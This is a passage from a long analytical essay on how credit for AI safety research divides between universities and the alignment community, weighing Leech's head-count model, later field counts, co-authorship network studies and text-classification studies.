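| Venue | Preprint and forum, then ICLR | Preprint and forum, then Anthropic's blog |
| Motive | Alignment | Alignment |
| Ancestry | Mostly recent alignment research | Mostly recent alignment research |

If credit is split equally among co-authors, as it was for circuit breakers, Anthropic gets 18% of the credit for the Wichers paper when only its employees count, and 36% when its fellows count too. In the Tan paper, the one-seventh share of the co-author Africa goes to a government, which neither label covers.

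The funding is easier to classify. Tan's group acknowledged grants from Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Wichers paper's funding came from the alignment community only if a lab that pays for safety fellowships counts as part of that community.

Under the venue rule, both papers reached academics and the forum on the same day. Forum comments also served as a partial peer review. One commenter suspected that inoculating clean data would teach a model to ignore instructions. Wichers tested this and updated the paper to report that inoculation had hurt instruction-following on the Reddit data but not on the coding data. Tan's paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, also went through conventional review. The preprint's title said the technique can "suppress" traits, and the ICLR version's title changed this to "reduce".

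Both papers give alignment as a reason for the work. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers described a more ambitious hope that a single general instruction to "play the training game" could keep a model from becoming misaligned throughout training. The researcher considered the results somewhat discouraging for that idea.

Inoculation prompting is most unusual in its ancestry. The methods behind RLHF and activation steering came largely from academic research, but the closest precedents for inoculation were a few months old and came from the same circle of alignment researchers. Research on training models with text labelled by type or quality goes back to at least 2019, but it is less closely related. By 2025 the alignment community had produced enough research for a new technique to build directly on it.

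Inoculation prompting belongs mostly to the alignment community if it is classified by its funding, its motive or the work it directly built on. There is no good way to classify it by its people. Tan listed a university and a nonprofit on the same paper, posts on the Alignment Forum, and co-wrote a survey of representation engineering with David Krueger, the professor who had asked safety researchers why they didn't publish. Counting him as half academic would produce a figure for the universities' share without showing what he learned or did there.

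The double discovery also affects who deserves credit. Universities would likely have produced activation steering without the alignment community, since one of its two probable co-discoverers was at Harvard. Both groups behind inoculation prompting worked in or near the alignment community, so the community has a stronger claim to credit for that technique. No single fellowship programme has as strong a claim, because Tan's group reached the idea without one.

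## A dispute over totals: how large is the academic contribution to AI safety?

A reader can divide the credit for inoculation prompting by looking up its eighteen authors, but doing the same for the whole field requires first deciding which of tens of thousands of AI academics count. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, attempted this in 2020 with a rough numerical model in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The field has changed too much for his figures to serve as a current estimate, but a newer count wouldn't settle the disagreement in the replies to his post.

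### Leech's model

Effective altruists often recommended AI safety on the grounds that hardly anyone worked on it. Leech quoted several versions of this claim. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Seb Farquhar put the field's total funding at $9.09 million in 2018, and noted that he had left out people who had other reasons for working on topics such as auditing and transparency. Nick Bostrom said that any one of the company buildings along a highway had more resources than humanity was spending on the problem. Such numbers had helped persuade Leech, but he came to think they missed a lot of useful research by people outside the alignment community.

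Leech identified that research using a taxonomy of fields by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, which included safe handovers of control between AI systems and people, and parts of algorithmic fairness. He thought the most obvious overlap was transparency, which academics wanted for current systems and which was a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. Leech assumed only that at least some work on current systems would help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.

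His model works as follows:

1. Estimate how many academic computer scientists work on AI. Leech's figure was 84,000 to 103,000.
2. Estimate the share of AI work that goes into making systems more capable (C) and the share that goes into short-term safety (S).
3. Estimate how much of the capabilities work also helps with short-term safety (CS), and how much short-term safety work also helps with long-term safety (SL).
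4. Calculate the relevant share of all academic AI work as (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL), and multiply it by the number of academics.
5. Reduce the result by 80%, on the assumption that a unit of adjacent work is worth a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at AGI.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 90,000 academics, with C at 90%, S at 2%, and both CS and SL at 5%. The relevant share is then 0.325%, or about 290 people, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of 58. For comparison, Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 among them who worked on alignment full time. The discounted total is proportional to SL, which nobody has measured, so it would be 12 if SL were 1% and 234 if SL were 20%.

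Leech concluded that the contribution of academics outside the community was of at least the same order of magnitude as the community's. He called the interval around his estimate "vast", although its lower end was above zero, and told readers not to trust the averages. He was confident only that the academic contribution was notable.

Leech meant the model to be conservative, so he set the discount high and left out industry, social science and the advantages of universities, such as their supply of experienced supervisors. He also left out CHAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He guessed that "maybe a third" of the alignment community's work took place at universities, and credited all of it to the community to avoid counting it twice. This is a reasonable way to find a lower bound for everyone else, but it means that his "academic contribution" excludes the academics who worked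 on alignment most directly, which readers wouldn't guess from the title alone.

### Shlegeris and the size of the discount

Buck Shlegeris, later a co-founder of Redwood Research, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. He thought the discount was probably too small, because alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and people trying to do something else would seldom help with its core problems. He would much rather have had the alignment community's output from the previous ten years than everyone else's, and he guessed that the community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

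This disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A split of 70 to 30 is a ratio of 2.3 to 1, so the two contributions are well within the same order of magnitude, and Leech had claimed little more than that. The two men differed more over the discount. If relevant academics outnumbered the community by ten to one, then with an 80% discount they would contribute twice as much as the community, or two thirds of the total. Their share would fall to 30% only with a discount of about 96%.

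Shlegeris also criticised the check that Leech had run on his model. Leech had listed examples of useful mainstream work, including TAMER, one of the precedents for RLHF. Shlegeris counted nine from two decades. Leech had then named two pieces of community work from 2019 alone that he considered more significant than any of the nine, including the analysis of mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that pursue goals of their own. Shlegeris said this hardly fitted the claim that the two sides were about equally productive. Leech replied that he had merely happened across the nine, and was encouraged that "even I" could find so many. But a list compiled that way is weak evidence for or against equal productivity.

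Shlegeris doubted that senior academics, as supervisors, would have useful advice about long-term alignment. Leech agreed that this might be another crux, since he had assumed that general skill in AI research transfers fairly well to alignment. He also accepted that weighting work by value would be better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone knew of a review of alignment contributions that would make such weighting possible.

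### Accepting the premises but not the conclusion

Another commenter, who largely agreed with Shlegeris, went through Leech's argument step by step.

| Leech's step | The commenter's answer |
|---|---|
| The alignment community is small beside even one academic subfield | Agreed |
| Capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety | Agreed, though perhaps by less than Leech thought |
| Short-term safety overlaps with long-term safety | Agreed, though perhaps by less than Leech thought |
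| So AI safety is less neglected than people had claimed | Literally true, but it may not matter |
| Academia will probably do more over time and dwarf the community | Strongly agreed, if "academia" also includes industry |

The fourth answer is based on a comparison with animal welfare. Thousands of academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on farming or on which animals can suffer, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made the same point about causes in general. For example, most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. If every cause receives such indirect help, counting it only for AI safety makes the comparison between causes unfair.

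Leech replied that the absolute amount still matters to people planning their work, who need to know whether thousands of researchers are about to join them. The objection is also weak in an argument about credit. Todd and the commenter were discussing where the next donation or career would do the most good, and indirect work may cancel out when causes are compared that way. But someone who asks where the useful research came from has to include indirect work.

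When Leech later summed up the replies, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He said the model would be far more useful if someone could replace the head count with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

### Whether motive should count

Leech's model gives academic work less credit for two separate reasons. The overlap figures represent how much of the research applies to long-term safety. The 80% discount is partly about motive, because it lowers the credit for research whose authors weren't trying to solve the problem. Leech admitted that he had relied on the overlap figures to capture the effect of trying to solve the problem, and that this might not be appropriate. He thought that how often scientists solve a problem by accident deserved its own post.

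One commenter guessed that working on a relevant topic without knowing about the risk might reduce the amount of useful work by only 10%, or by as much as 98%. Academic research would be worth 45 times as much under the first guess as under the second, so the effect of motive alone could decide the dispute. The commenter concluded that if motive matters that much, persuading academics to care about the risk would be enormously valuable, and ignoring them would be a mistake.

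Another commenter proposed judging research by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities, regardless of the researchers' motives. This person thought nearly all of the community's work would pass this test and most mainstream work wouldn't. But if Christiano's critics are right that RLHF mainly sped up commercial AI, the community's best-known technique fails it.

People also disagree about what the research is supposed to achieve. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) distinguishes the longtermist safety community from safety engineers, who have a long history of assuring real-world autonomous systems. Leech used "AI safety" to mean anything that helps to control AGI. Anyone who uses the term as safety engineers do will find far more AI safety work at universities, even if they agree with Leech about who did what.

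The clearest challenge to judging research by its motive came in a 2022 forum discussion of a post surveying alignment research groups. A reader listed professors the survey had missed, grouped by how closely they were connected to the community. Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were in the closer group, and Percy Liang was in the more distant one. One of the survey's authors had spent about two hours on academic papers and websites, and had found the work quite quick to summarise but the motives hard to work out. Another participant replied that a lot of research could be relevant to existential risk without being motivated by it, and that some of it was more relevant than research that had that motivation. This participant urged the community to evaluate work by its technical content instead of its motivation.

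Others in the discussion explained that motives were hard to identify because a single paper might have several. The problem might be interesting, a student might like it, and someone in the group might have thoughts about safety. One participant still wanted authors to explain the relevance themselves, since academics normally have to say why readers should care about their papers.

The advice to judge a technique by its content is right for settling credit, because by then the technique exists and people can test it. CCS's authors had an explicit alignment motive, but the method has not proved especially promising for its original purpose. The Harvard group's version of activation steering worked regardless of its authors' motives. Motive is more useful when a funder has to guess which of two untested projects will stay on the problem. Shlegeris's objection was a prediction of this kind.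 He expected unfocused research to be less helpful, which is a claim about content that evidence could overturn.

The prediction may also be true on average but misleading. Someone replying to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, expected most academic safety work to be near-term, flawed or accidentally helpful to capabilities, but thought 0.05% of it might prove critical simply because academia is so large. If value is that concentrated, a head count is a poor measure of either side's contribution.

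### Moving twenty people

How Leech counts university-based alignment researchers can change the total as much as his discount can. In an invented field of 170 people, 100 are plainly academics, 50 plainly belong to the alignment community, and 20 fit both descriptions. The last column applies Leech's 80% discount only to the first 100, because the 20 who fit both descriptions work on alignment directly.

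| Where the 20 go | Academic share by head count | Academic share after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 120 of 170, or 71% | 40 of 90, or 44% |
| Alignment community | 100 of 170, or 59% | 20 of 90, or 22% |
| Half to each | 110 of 170, or 65% | 30 of 90, or 33% |

Classifying the 20 researchers as academics rather than community members raises the academic share by 12 percentage points by head count. After the discount, it doubles the share, because each of the 20 counts as much as five ordinary academics. If both sides count all 20, academia has 71% of the field by head count and the community has 41%, which adds up to 112%.

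Shlegeris's estimate changes in the same way. He credited the community, as Leech defined it, with 70% of the value. Leech guessed that a third of the community's work came from universities. If that work was about as valuable as the rest, it accounts for 23% of the total value. Adding the other academics' 30% gives universities 53%. Shlegeris's estimate is therefore compatible with universities having produced most of the value, provided that "academic" refers to where people worked.

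Leech would be one of the 20. He has a doctorate in AI from Bristol and co-founded Arb, a research consultancy, according to Foresight Institute's *Gavin Leech*. His CV lists work on activation engineering in 2023 and a current role as a regrantor at Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects. He declared his doctoral studies as a conflict of interest in the 2020 post, but readers might equally have suspected him of favouring the other side.

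### Head counts since 2020

Later counts mostly measure the alignment community and some of the academics near it. Stephen McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 others. It defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is close to the motive rule. In practice, McAleese went organisation by organisation, listing professors' groups, such as Steinhardt's and Krueger's, alongside companies and nonprofits. When a commenter pointed out that he had counted some Alignment Forum authors twice, he checked them by hand and put about 80 people in a category called "Other", which combined independent researchers, MATS participants and graduate students, including Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research.

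In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) compared three methods of estimating the number of full-time technical researchers and got quite different results.

| Method | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the AI Watch database | 76–536 | 196 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 125–1,848 | 580 |
| McAleese's list, adjusted | 110–552 | 267 |

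Leech's method gave an estimate nearly three times the mean estimate from the database, even though Hilton had excluded indirect work and adapted Leech's proportions to match. The database is also not a neutral list of useful researchers, since Rice, who built it, describes an entry as mostly a "sociological indication" that someone is associated with the AI safety communities. Hilton combined the three methods and estimated a total of about 400 people (range 200 to 1,000), a quarter of them in governance, strategy and advocacy.

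The most recent detailed count seems to be McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The technical figure had been growing by 21% a year and would reach about 730 in 2026 if that rate continued.

Roughly 130 of the 600, a little over a fifth, belong to university groups, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety. In 2020 Leech cited this centre as an example of useful work from outside the community, because it covered many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. Five years later McAleese counted it as a safety organisation. Anyone who compared the two posts to measure the field's growth would therefore mistake some reclassification for growth.

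McAleese didn't classify anyone by funding, so a professor with a grant from an alignment donor counts only if the professor's group is on his list. Krueger and Dan Klein, for example, both received money from the same Open Philanthropy programme, but the 2025 list has 15 people in Krueger's group and no entry for Klein's. Under the funding rule, both would belong to the alignment community.

A researcher at CHAI objected that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only people who worked at AI safety organisations. Many academics, he said, worked on safety more or less full time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. He estimated that CHAI had about 18 technical researchers, whereas McAleese had listed 10, and noted that several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had used organisations as a stand-in for the field. He said his count would miss,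 for example, someone who identifies as a language model researcher but spends part of the week on new alignment methods.

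## What co-authorship and text analysis show about the division

Co-authorship gives some evidence of whether researchers on the two sides worked together, which a head count of each side can't show. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Anna Thieser and another doctoral student in social science, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

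Chains of co-authors link over 95% of these authors in a single network. Thieser and her co-author think that a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds this network together, and that many of this group moved between academia and industry mid-career. If so, universities, nonprofits and labs are in contact largely through people such as Christiano and Burns, who also make the labels harder to apply.

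### What a connected network can hide

A network can be connected and still sharply divided. Two groups of 900 people, each connected internally, form a single network if just one paper has authors from both. The 95% figure is also less unusual than it sounds. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* built similar networks from papers published between 1995 and 1999 in physics, biomedicine and computer science. The largest connected group held between 57% and 93% of the authors, and more than 80% in most of the databases. Newman thought the lowest figure, for computer science, reflected poor coverage.

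Long author lists make a connected network more likely, because one person who co-writes two ten-author papers can connect 19 people. The 200 safety papers average at least nine authors, while the computer science papers Newman studied averaged 2.2.

The safety network also pools eleven years of papers. Newman used only five years, partly so that the network would stay roughly the same throughout. Someone who wrote a paper at a university in 2016 and another at a lab in 2024 connects two sets of colleagues who may never have been in touch. Pooling could easily hide the interpretability split of roughly 2021 to 2023, as well as the earlier period in which, as Krueger recalls, most academics dismissed alignment. Saphra told Transformer that safety research has since become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so recent papers may supply many of the links. Separate networks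 for the early and late years would test this.

### Weighting large papers

In the safety network, a pair of authors gets a stronger tie from a short author list than from a long one. For a paper with n authors, each pair gets a weight of

1 / √(n − 1)

Thieser and her co-author call this Newman's weighting, but Newman's original formula is 1 / (n − 1), without the square root. He assumed that scientists divide their time equally among their co-authors, so the weights of each author's ties from one paper add up to 1. With the square root, the total grows with the number of authors.

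| Authors on the paper | Weight per pair, safety study | Weight per pair, Newman | One author's total, safety study | One author's total, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.447 | 0.200 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.186 | 0.034 | 5.39 | 1 |

The two students wanted to keep papers with many authors from dominating the network. Without weighting, a 30-author paper would add 29 times as much to the network as a 6-author paper, because it has 435 pairs of authors instead of 15. The students' formula reduces this to 12 times, and Newman's reduces it to 5.

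Newman called his formula only a first approximation, and other researchers have rejected it. *Scientific success from the perspective of the strength of weak ties* (2021) gives every pair of co-authors one unit per joint paper, arguing that Newman's version ignores the benefits of working in a group and people's tendency to stay with earlier partners. The choice of weights could affect which authors appear most important, but it can't affect how many authors the network connects, since any positive weight is a connection.

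### Do people with several affiliations hold the field together?

The students measured importance by betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other people pass through a given person. If two ten-author papers share one author, that author lies on the shortest path between each of the nine others on the first paper and each of the nine others on the second, giving the shared author a count of 81 and the other 18 people a count of zero.

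Thieser and her co-author report that authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Taken literally, these figures contradict each other. The network has 1,815 people, so about 454 are above the 75th percentile, and 60% of those is 272 people, but 10% of the whole network is only 181.

The likely explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of zero. Someone with a single paper in the collection always scores zero, because that paper links all their co-authors directly. If more than three quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the authors "above" it are everyone with a score above zero. Both percentages can be right only if there are at most about 300 such people.

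Only authors with at least two papers in the collection can have betweenness above zero, and only they can show different affiliations across papers. Comparing them with the whole network therefore largely compares people who appear repeatedly with people who appear once. Suppose 300 authors have two or more papers, all 300 have betweenness above zero, and 181 of them have several affiliations. Those 181 would be just under 10% of the network and just over 60% of the people with betweenness above zero. These shares would match the published result even if having several affiliations made no difference to betweenness among the 300.

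The students add that the pattern holds whichever threshold they use. It would also hold in the invented case, since about 60% of the people in any random selection from the 300 would have several affiliations. Newman found that writing many papers is always a good way to become well connected, so the useful comparison would be between authors with the same number of papers, some of whom had changed institutions. The students report neither this comparison nor a second possible test, which is whether removing authors with several affiliations breaks up the network more than removing equally productive authors who stayed at one institution.

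Their conclusion may still be right. People who change jobs meet new colleagues and write with them, so it would be surprising if moving had no effect on betweenness, but the published percentages can't show how large the effect is. The students' finding that most people with several affiliations moved in mid-career is more informative, because it means they are not mainly doctoral students who graduated and took a job at a lab.

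### Links between institutions

The students also drew a network of institutions, in which two institutions are linked when their staff write a paper together. The link's weight is ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A ten-author paper split five and five gives a weight of 3.26, and one split nine and one gives 2.30. Elite universities are the most central institutions on a measure that counts links to well-connected partners more heavily. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower, because they wrote less with outsiders.

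Assortativity measures whether links tend to join institutions of the same type. It is 1 if every link does, 0 if links join the types as often as chance would predict, and negative if links mostly join different types. The students found 0.087. If half of all links would join institutions of the same type by chance, that value means about 54% do. By this measure, universities, companies and nonprofits choose partners with very little regard to type.

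However, the measure leaves out in-house work. A paper by twenty Anthropic employees creates no link between institutions, so it doesn't affect assortativity, even though it is the kind of paper an insular company would produce. Assortativity therefore shows which partners institutions choose when they collaborate, not how often they collaborate. This may be why the students found distinct academic and company clusters in the network of individuals, which includes in-house papers.

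The types are also types of employer, so the result has the same weaknesses as the employer rule. A paper by CHAI and Redwood Research links a university to a nonprofit, which lowers assortativity. Under the motive rule, the same paper could fall entirely within the alignment community. Low assortativity is good evidence that the alignment community had members and collaborators at universities, but much weaker evidence of contact with academics who had no other connection to that community.

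### A collection drawn from a canon

The students' method of choosing papers makes such academics hard to find. They wanted to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, so they started from landmark papers and expanded the list by hand, following X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the publications of prominent researchers. They then checked it against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best AI safety posts, CHAI's recommended materials, Boaz Barak's syllabus at Harvard, and the references in Hendrycks's textbook.

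A co-authorship network built almost entirely from papers that the alignment community reads is likely to omit research the community overlooked. It would leave out the academics who complained in 2023 that the safety community had ignored their papers. The network therefore can't show how separate the alignment community was from other researchers.

Commenters on LessWrong raised related objections. One thought 200 papers was far too few, because MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and adding the papers listed by fellowship programmes and similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. The commenter also suspected that universities look central partly because fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this was possible and added that fellows may list their graduate programme instead of the fellowship. They said they would check how common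 it was. Short placements, like those behind the inoculation papers, could also inflate the number of people with several affiliations.

The students also agreed that they should compare their results with a larger, less selective collection, and planned to do so eventually. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared keywords would misrepresent a fragmented field.

Another commenter proposed studying citations and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers. Thieser replied that they had seriously considered it but had not found a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and that a citation can express either approval or criticism. Her reasons are sound, but many of the complaints about the alignment community concerned missing citations, and co-authorship data can't be used to test those complaints.

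Thieser also wants a comparison field, perhaps research on making AI more capable or the design of blockchain mechanisms. A comparison is needed to tell whether people who change employers matter more in AI safety than in other subjects with close ties to industry. The students promised a follow-up after a month of collecting feedback but don't seem to have published it yet.

### Trading zones

Thieser and her co-author describe AI safety as a "trading zone", a term from the historian of physics Peter Galison. He borrowed the idea from anthropologists' accounts of peoples who trade although they speak different languages and attach different meanings to the goods. These peoples develop a simplified language to trade in but remain distinct. Galison argued that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics cooperated in this way. They could agree on how to use a result in a particular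 project without agreeing on what it ultimately meant.

In the students' version, universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while respecting one another's autonomy. The students argue that neither a unified field nor separate but overlapping communities would be expected to have dense clusters of similar institutions joined by ties between different kinds. The claim about overlapping communities is hard to accept, because they should look much like that, with the clusters as the communities and the ties as the overlap.

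Their data also cover only part of what makes a trading zone. Co-authorship is evidence of cooperation, but a list of authors doesn't show who supplied the money or the computers, or whether the partners understood their joint work differently. Researchers who leave a university for a lab in mid-career also fit the idea badly, because traders go home after an exchange and these researchers stay. If they are the people who connect the network, migration is a better comparison than trade.

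Some of the techniques offer better support for Galison's idea. Burns emphasized different aspects of CCS to machine learning researchers than to alignment researchers, and both groups could use the method without sharing its larger purpose. "Mechanistic interpretability" also resembled a trading term for a time, since people in both groups used it but meant different things by it.

### How a measured split looks

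Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a much stronger division, but it was between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. Their network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, which avoids comparing repeat authors with people who appear once.

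They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side, compared with 73.5% of those involving safety researchers and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the two sides counts against each side separately but only once in the total. The two lower figures imply that for every collaboration between the sides, there were about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so about 4.92 of every 5.92 collaborations, or 83.1%, stayed within one side.

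This calculation has no place for mixed authors, yet it gives exactly the published total. Roytburg and Miller therefore appear to have left mixed authors out of this measure or assigned each of them to a side. But mixed authors are 51% of the people in the network. A reader who sees only the 83.1% would not guess that about half of the authors had written something that matched both lists. (The label is easy to earn, though, because the lists overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword.)

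Their figures come to an assortativity of about 0.66, compared with 0.087 for the institutions in the LessWrong study. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first describes authors and the second describes institutions, but they give an idea of the difference between a strong and a weak division.

Roytburg and Miller also checked their results against chance by randomly shuffling the labels among the same authors. The share of collaboration within each side was higher than chance would produce. The test gave weaker support to their claim that a few brokers connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, compared with 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network and would appear between almost any two groups. Newman found a similar pattern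 in physics, where on average 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist passed through a single collaborator. A few important connectors are normal in science, which is another reason to be careful with the claim that AI safety depends on them.

The distances between authors are more mixed evidence of separation:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
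| Both in safety | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of the pairs with one author in each field would be connected within five steps, so the two fields are further apart than chance predicts. But a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller published the study, with the same main figures, in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

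None of this measures the division between academia and the alignment community. All the papers come from academic conferences, because the study excludes preprints and forum posts. The safety keywords include robustness, explainability and human feedback, which many researchers study without any tie to the alignment community. The study would probably put a Berkeley professor and a Redwood employee who both write about interpretability on the same side. It is more useful as a model for testing whether a division exists. Someone could label authors as academic, alignment community or both, shuffle the labels, and see whether the real network is more divided than the shuffled ones. Nobody seems to have done this yet, and the result would depend heavily on which of the six rules they used to assign the labels.

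### What text can and can't separate

Researchers have also looked for a division in what people write. The first large attempt was Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), which collected alignment research from forums and preprint servers. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from their cited references, and it had an AUC (the measure used earlier for anomaly detectors) of 0.75.

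The classifier did well above guessing, but the two groups of texts still overlap a lot. The result is also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how well a classifier could distinguish robotics papers from the papers they cite. Kirchner and colleagues represented each text with a model trained partly on citations, so some of the classifier's success may reflect who cites whom rather than vocabulary.

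Other results in the same study are evidence against there being two separate literatures. The authors described the transition from forum posts to preprints as "fluent". When they sorted the research into clusters, one cluster's leading authors included Stuart Russell, Berkeley robotics professor Sergey Levine, and Stuart Armstrong, who is known for his posts on the alignment forums. Most of the six rules would put Levine and Armstrong on opposite sides.

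Even a perfect classifier would show only that two sets of texts differ. The difference could come from subject, audience or house style, and the same person could have written both sets. A classifier could probably distinguish Burns's conference paper from his forum post about the same work. Vocabulary can also exaggerate a difference in substance. If Casper was right that "superposition" and "entanglement" named the same problem, a classifier would separate papers that ought to have cited each other. A fairer test would compare forum posts and conference papers on one narrow subject, such as probing, after putting them in the same format.

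Later studies have mostly used a different division. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found different emphases but shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers came from two conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they built the safety set by adding papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers to an earlier review. Some differences between the two sets may therefore come from comparing conference proceedings with a lab's own list of publications. The safety organisations include CHAI, MIRI, OpenAI and Meta, so this study also groups academics with the alignment community. It leaves out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary metadata.

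Forum users have also made datasets. *A genealogy of AI safety* covers 323 events and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. The number of recorded events surged from 2015 to 2017, as the first technical directions appeared. Its compiler warns that yearly counts reflect how many events the dataset captured, not how much work people did, so it is a better guide to the order in which directions appeared than to how much each community contributed.

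The vocabulary of alignment has spread since 2022. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read 790 titles and abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, and judged 497 to be about alignment. They then kept 281 papers that dealt with text and social questions, and needed 25 labels to describe what models were meant to align with. A classifier that treats the word "alignment" as a sign of the alignment community would now assign hundreds of NLP papers to that community.
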